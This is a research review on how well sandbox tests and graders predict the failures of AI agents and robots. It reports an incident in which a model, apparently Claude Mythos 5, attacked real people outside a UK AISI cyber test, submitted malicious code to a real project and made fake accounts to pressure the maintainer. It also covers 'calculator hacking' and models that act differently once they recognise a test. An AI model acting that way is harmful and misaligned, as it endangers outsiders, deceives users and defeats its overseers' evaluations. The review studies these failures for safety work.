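τ-bench's grader checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither side is always right. A customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database, and some of τ-bench's tasks are known to be faulty. But the grader can't detect an agent that reaches the right database entry while leaving the customer confused.

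Graders for programming agents usually run automated tests on the agent's code. The research organisation METR (2026) compared these tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without being told who or what had written them.

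Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. When METR counted every change that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still about half of their automated test scores.

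Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A reader who knew that only automated tests counted could have predicted this, because such tests run the code without checking its style. But maintainers also rejected changes that broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the problem. Predicting those failures would have required knowing what each project's tests left out.

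METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual checking tools. The study doesn't compare models trained with different graders, so it can't show whether rewarding agents for passing tests made their code worse. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

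An earlier METR comparison was smaller, with 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The tasks were much harder. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this to be rare in its sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

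### Nothing outside the task

In a closed sandbox, an agent can attack anything it finds without harming outsiders. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the agent has no incentive to check whether a target is part of the exercise. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which some of the possible targets were real.

AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of the 43 runs with the company's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious of these runs, the model submitted malicious code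 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

The project did not accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and AISI acknowledging that its own design choices had partly enabled it.

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue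 with a simulator in place of the internet.

They made as many as 16 such edits. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would be outside the rules and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

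A lack of information therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

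To test whether the incident was a fluke, they also built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
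| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

None of this shows that training in sandboxes caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing the task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack details of how the companies trained their models. Mythos 5 may also have acted differently from what it said because its safety training worked for direct questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them in sandboxes that penalise attacks on outsiders, and compare how they behave.

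Sandbox training may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers commonly train such models in sandboxes and the attack rates ranged from 0 to 60%. The note "everything within reach belongs to the exercise" would have been enough to identify this failure in advance, but not to predict which models would attack or how often.

Such a note can also be wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online. A search through about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, found no other cases as serious. The search doesn't give a failure rate, because an agent without internet access can't attack outside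 systems.

Monitoring might have been a more useful precaution than better predictions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this year's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

### Evaluation awareness

An agent shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is being tested. A simplified environment may contain clues to this that are absent in real use. If the agent responds to those clues, its behaviour in that environment is no longer representative of its behaviour in deployment.

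Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the runs that it takes to be real, and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the developers will measure a violation rate of

(1 − a) × 10%.

With a = 0.9, the rate is 1% in the sandbox but 10% in deployment. Running more sandbox tests makes the developers more confident in the 1% figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

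This means that a simplification can matter to a forecast even if it has no bearing on the task. The refund agent might recognise its sandbox because no tool ever times out or because every customer writes in complete sentences. Evaluation awareness also makes reliance harder to measure, because removing a simplification may make the task harder and the environment more convincing, and the change in score then reflects both.

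A sandbox can overestimate an agent's bad behaviour, because an agent that believes its targets are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. It can also underestimate that behaviour, because an agent that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual.

The AISI experiments show signs of both. While working on the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. Because of this, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident, and they caution that its 32% attack rate might not match its behaviour on the real internet.

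Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included a suggestion that its conduct might be under test. Such suggestions were much more common in runs of more recent Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked. Opus 5.5 also never attacked in the replays, and after reading its reasoning, the researchers thought that suspicion of a test might partly explain this. They therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better training and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this.

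There is also evidence that awareness matters less than this suggests. The link between awareness and good behaviour comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways, not from making the same model more or less suspicious. GPT-5.5 didn't attack in any of the challenges, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, such as difficulty carrying out the attack, rather than suspicion or concern about harm. It might attack if those obstacles were removed, whether or not it noticed the test.

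Mythos 5 provides the clearest case of a simulation reflecting real behaviour, because it attacked on the real internet and again in the simulated challenges. Most of the eight models also described the online services they were using as real more often than as simulated.

Agents also sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July. If an agent makes that mistake in real use, its behaviour in an obvious simulation is some evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

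Good behaviour is harder to interpret when an agent suspects it is being tested, and what the agent writes doesn't fully reveal what it suspects. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test of its conduct while working, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct in 45% of cases. It may have recognised some of the tests without saying so, or the question may have given it the idea.

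AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, so its researchers have to find the details that let an agent recognize a test. These details may be quite different from the simplifications that make the task easier.

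## Experiments that forecast failure before deployment

Most studies of robots, cars and software agents explain failures after they happen. A few research groups have instead predicted failures and then tested their predictions, using robot arms, smart homes and chatbots.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a stated probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)² across forecasts, where p is the forecast probability of a failure and o is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

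Suppose the delivery vehicle makes five approaches on wet roads and five on dry roads, and overruns on four of the wet approaches and none of the dry. Two developers had forecast the results. One knew that the simulator contained only dry roads and put the probability of an overrun at 80% on each wet approach and 10% on each dry one. The other ignored the list of simplifications and put it at 40% on every approach.

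| Approaches | 80% wet, 10% dry | 40% for all |
|---|---|---|
| Four wet, with an overrun | 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 |
| One wet, without | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Five dry, without | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.16 = 0.80 |
| Average of all ten | 0.085 | 0.24 |

The second developer predicted the overall rate exactly but did much worse, because a single rate doesn't distinguish dangerous approaches from safe ones.

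If the true probability of failure is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is smallest when the forecaster states q itself, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. The second term comes from chance. No forecaster can remove it, and it makes scores hard to compare across tasks. If only 1% of approaches end in an overrun, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099 on average. That looks far better than 0.085, but it requires no knowledge of brakes or roads.

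A score therefore needs a *baseline*, a forecast anyone could make without the list, such as the failure rate of the previous version. If developers who use the list don't predict failures more accurately than the baseline, the list has not improved their forecast.

### Early work

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used simulated evolution to produce robot controllers, as Jakobi had. They suspected that the controllers with the best simulated scores often exploit whatever the simulator models badly. They therefore judged each controller on both its simulated score and how closely its real behaviour was likely to match its simulated behaviour.

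The researchers occasionally ran a controller on the real robot and measured how far its behaviour departed from the simulation, since testing every candidate this way would have taken far too many trials. A statistical model then estimated the departure for untested controllers. With about ten experiments on the physical robot, they found controllers that worked well and transferred well, for both a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one.

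This approach doesn't need a list of simplifications, but it also can't identify them. For example, it might show that jerky gaits transfer badly, but not that the simulated friction is wrong.

In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap in the automatic design of robot swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2020) designed control software in one simulator and tested it in a deliberately altered copy, which they called a "pseudo-reality". Performance dropped there, as it had on physical robots in earlier experiments. This was not a forecast, because they had chosen the alteration by trial and error to reproduce those earlier results. In a second experiment, they drew many altered simulators at random and found the same pattern. They suggest that developers could use such random alterations to judge how well a design method will perform in reality.

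The altered simulators were not necessarily more complex than the original, so a mismatch between training and testing can lower scores on its own. When developers remove a simplification to test whether an agent relies on it, part of any drop in score may therefore come from the change itself rather than the added realism.

In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) forecast the real-robot ranking of about 60 reinforcement-learning policies for grasping a cube. They multiplied each policy's simulated score by a measure of how familiar real camera images were to the policy's neural network. The combined score ranked the policies better than either part alone. It required only dozens of real images, while testing a single policy on the robot took more than an hour.

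### Predictive Red Teaming

In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar measure of familiarity to predict success rates. They trained two policies to grasp objects by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink background. Both policies succeeded in about 65% of real trials under these conditions.

The researchers then chose twelve changes: three colours of light, three background colours, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. For each change, the method works as follows:

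1. An image-editing model alters 100 ordinary camera images to show the change. A second model checks the edits and discards bad ones.
2. The policy processes each edited image, and the program records the list of numbers with which the policy's network represents it.
3. The program measures the distance from this list to the closest ones from ordinary training images.
4. It flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the policy's normal failure rate, here about 35%.
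5. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that the program doesn't flag. If it flags 90 of 100, the prediction is 10%.

The distance depends on the policy, so two policies trained on the same data can get different forecasts. The method therefore accounts for what each policy relies on as well as how deployment differs from training.

Moving the table a few centimetres up or down cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the change in height would do much more damage. Intuition might suggest the opposite, because the training data contained objects in many positions on the table, and a person seems more likely to confuse a policy than a small change in height.

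More than 500 real trials tested the forecasts. The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, and the rank correlations across the twelve changes were 0.8 and 0.7. With only about 20 real trials per change, chance alone would produce an average difference of up to about 0.1, so the forecasts for the first policy were about as accurate as the experiment could show, and those for the second were clearly worse.

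In their main text, Majumdar and colleagues don't compare these errors with a baseline, such as predicting the same loss for every change, or mention fixing the forecasts before the trials. They used different settings for the distance measure for the two policies, and found that accuracy for the second policy depended on those settings. If they chose the settings after seeing the real results, the forecasts would look better than they were.

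The forecasts did help with repairs. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most. After further training, success under those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose under other lighting and backgrounds for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in an image, such as the weight of the bin in Hickok's experiment.

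Researchers can use a simulator to search for such physical problems. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) slightly changed the simulated shapes of objects until a policy failed. On a real arm, these shapes cut success from 90% to as low as 22.5%. The search can therefore find real weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot will encounter such shapes.

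Training logs can also guide the search for failures, but they go out of date as the agent learns. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an agent's training log to learn to predict which starting conditions would make it fail. When they reran the logged episodes of a simulated parking task with the finished agent, more than half of the recorded failures became successes.

### SimVerity: false clearances in a smart home

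Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, fixed probabilities in advance and compared them with several baselines. They studied *false clearances* in a smart home, where software switches lights and other devices. The *false clearance risk* is

P(failure in deployment | pass in the test environment).

It counts only the cases that the test environment passed, because those are the ones developers would allow into use.

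The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights. The researchers checked that a camera could reliably tell whether a light was on or off, then used it to repeat the trials with real lights. Whether the passes held up depended on what they checked and when.

| Check on the real light | False clearances |
|---|---|
| Had its status changed when the command returned? | 240 of 240 |
| Was its reported status correct at the chosen moment? | 20 of 240 |
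| Did the camera see the right state at that moment? | 42 of 240 |
| Was the light right once everything had settled? | 0 of 240 |

The 42 failures lasted less than a second and occurred when the software switched a light off. They hardly matter for a lamp, but the same delay could matter for a heater if another device operates as though the heater were already off. As with the missing brake delay, a list could have included this failure, but measurements were needed to determine the size of the risk.

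To forecast it, Zhan and colleagues collected 586 trials in nine sessions. They sorted the passes by what was being checked, whether the device was switching on or off, and which devices were involved. If k of n passes in a group had failed on the real devices, the forecast risk for that group was

(k + ½) / (n + 1).

The added half keeps the forecast from being certain after only a few trials. With no failures in ten trials, for example, the forecast chance of failure is 4.5% instead of zero.

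They then froze this *risk profile* and the rival forecasts, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files so that any later change would be visible. The test used a door sensor that controlled a lamp. The researchers had already run this combination with virtual devices but not with real ones, so the profile's forecast had to rely on data from other devices.

The first three test sessions had natural light. In the next eight, the researchers controlled the light with curtains. These are the Brier scores for what the camera saw:

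| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use only the devices involved and the time of the check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up each device's recorded delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

In all eleven sessions, the profile beat the second forecast, which was the main baseline in the later sessions. That forecast does not use the kind of property being checked or the direction of the switch, so the result suggests that knowing how a failure arises improves the forecast.

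The local lookup did better than the profile in seven of the eight later sessions. The profile scored better in the first three sessions, but the difference was within the margin of error. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that memorising each device's behaviour works best under stable conditions, while a more general profile may help when conditions change. For a developer who can measure the actual devices and expects nothing to change, the lookup is simpler and probably better.

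The eleven wins are also weaker evidence than they seem. Six of the eight later sessions produced identical results in all twelve trials, so they were nearly repeats of one another. All 132 test trials followed fixed scripts in one home. The passes in these trials came from the home's real control software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator. In a separate experiment where an AI agent chose the actions, the camera found 12 false clearances in 32 trials, again only when the agent switched lights off.

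The risk can differ greatly between sites. In 200 trials at two other sites, the three checks that didn't need a camera produced no false clearances. The device software there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The researchers did not run the risk profile at these sites, but the rates from the first home would clearly have been too high for them.

Adding a second simulator did not help. It runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate 40 of the 160 stored light trials, which were checked after 0.05 seconds. It gave the same result as the first simulator on each of the other 120, and both passed 21 trials in which the camera had recorded a failure. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the false clearance rate from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded the 40 unevaluated trials. The National Research Council had warned of the same problem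 with climate models that share approximations.

### Forecasts of language models in use

OpenAI has published forecasts of how often a language model would misbehave and checked them after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replayed conversations as the forecast for real use.

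For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the forecasts with real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. As their simplest baseline, they assumed every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model.

| Change in the real rate | Forecast closer than the baseline |
|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 categories |
| Smaller | 3 of 9 categories |

Averaged over all 20 categories, the forecasts did not beat the baseline. They were more useful for categories where behaviour had changed a lot, but developers don't know beforehand which categories those will be. The forecasts did beat the company's usual tests, which use conversations chosen because they had caused trouble before. Across three releases, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content, while the usual tests predicted 7.

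OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 messages, the real rate might be 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

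To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The users' messages were now the right ones, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. They concluded that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the replay used different software from the live service to generate replies. Someone could have listed that difference in advance, but its effect on this behaviour would have been hard to guess.

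This error would barely have affected the Brier score. When the real rate is 35.2 in 100,000, a forecast of 1.7 in 100,000 has an expected Brier score only 0.03% worse than that of a perfect forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a logarithmic score, which equals −log p when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability. On that score, the same forecast is 23% worse than a perfect one. Developers who forecast rare failures should therefore use a logarithmic score or report the ratio between forecast and real rates.

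Their experience also shows how easily a forecast can lose its independence. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found a copying mistake in the baseline, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it changed the forecasts from slightly better than the baseline on average to slightly worse, though neither difference was statistically significant.

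According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it may miss problems that develop as a user and a model respond to each other. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists it among the company's current methods.

Tests that don't start from real conversations can predict too few failures or too many. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had failed during internal use in ways its earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused the model's internal use and built new tests from the failures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, so a forecast based on those tests would have predicted too many failures.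 Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results considerably.

### A forecasting procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure developers can use to test whether their list of simplifications can predict failures. The example is the refund agent from the online shop, with invented figures.

1. *List the simplifications.* The developers write down what the sandbox leaves out, such as tools that time out, and ask people who know the live service to add to the list.
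2. *Rank them.* They do this as in a PIRT, and again once they have a trained agent.
3. *Remove one simplification at a time.* They measure how much the finished agent relies on each one, then test combinations of the most important ones.
4. *State probabilities.* The agent paid twice after 30% of simulated time-outs, so they forecast a 30% chance of a double payment after each real one. They also write down a baseline, such as the agent's overall error rate of 0.5%, and store both where nobody can change them.
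5. *Measure.* They check a random sample of real refunds, including those they expect to go well, and add extra cases with time-outs. The check has to be able to detect the failure, so they look at the payment records and not only at the agent's own report.
6. *Score.* They compare the forecast with the baseline and count the failures that were not on the list.

If 30 of 100 real time-outs lead to a double payment, the forecast scores 0.21 on those cases and the baseline 0.297. Across all refunds, the two scores would be almost the same, because only 0.4% of calls time out. The developers should therefore score the time-outs separately as well as the whole sample.

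Researchers have tested several of these steps together, but not the whole procedure.

| Study | List | Rank | Remove singly | State forecast | Measure | Beat a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues (reactor) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested |
| Kadian and colleagues (indoor robot) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Majumdar and colleagues (robot arm) | Partly | Yes | In edited images | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
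| Zhan and colleagues (smart home) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not always the local lookup |
| Williams and colleagues (chatbot) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not overall |

Predictive Red Teaming comes closest to the full procedure. But its policies learned by imitation, and its twelve changes were chosen as common weaknesses of such policies, not taken from a list of what the training data left out.

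As of December 2026, no study appears to have used a written list of a training environment's simplifications to forecast the failures of an agent trained there by reinforcement learning, and then scored the forecast. So it is not yet known whether working from such a list makes forecasts more accurate. Developers could test this by asking two teams to forecast the same agent's failures, giving the list to only one team, and comparing their scores after deployment.
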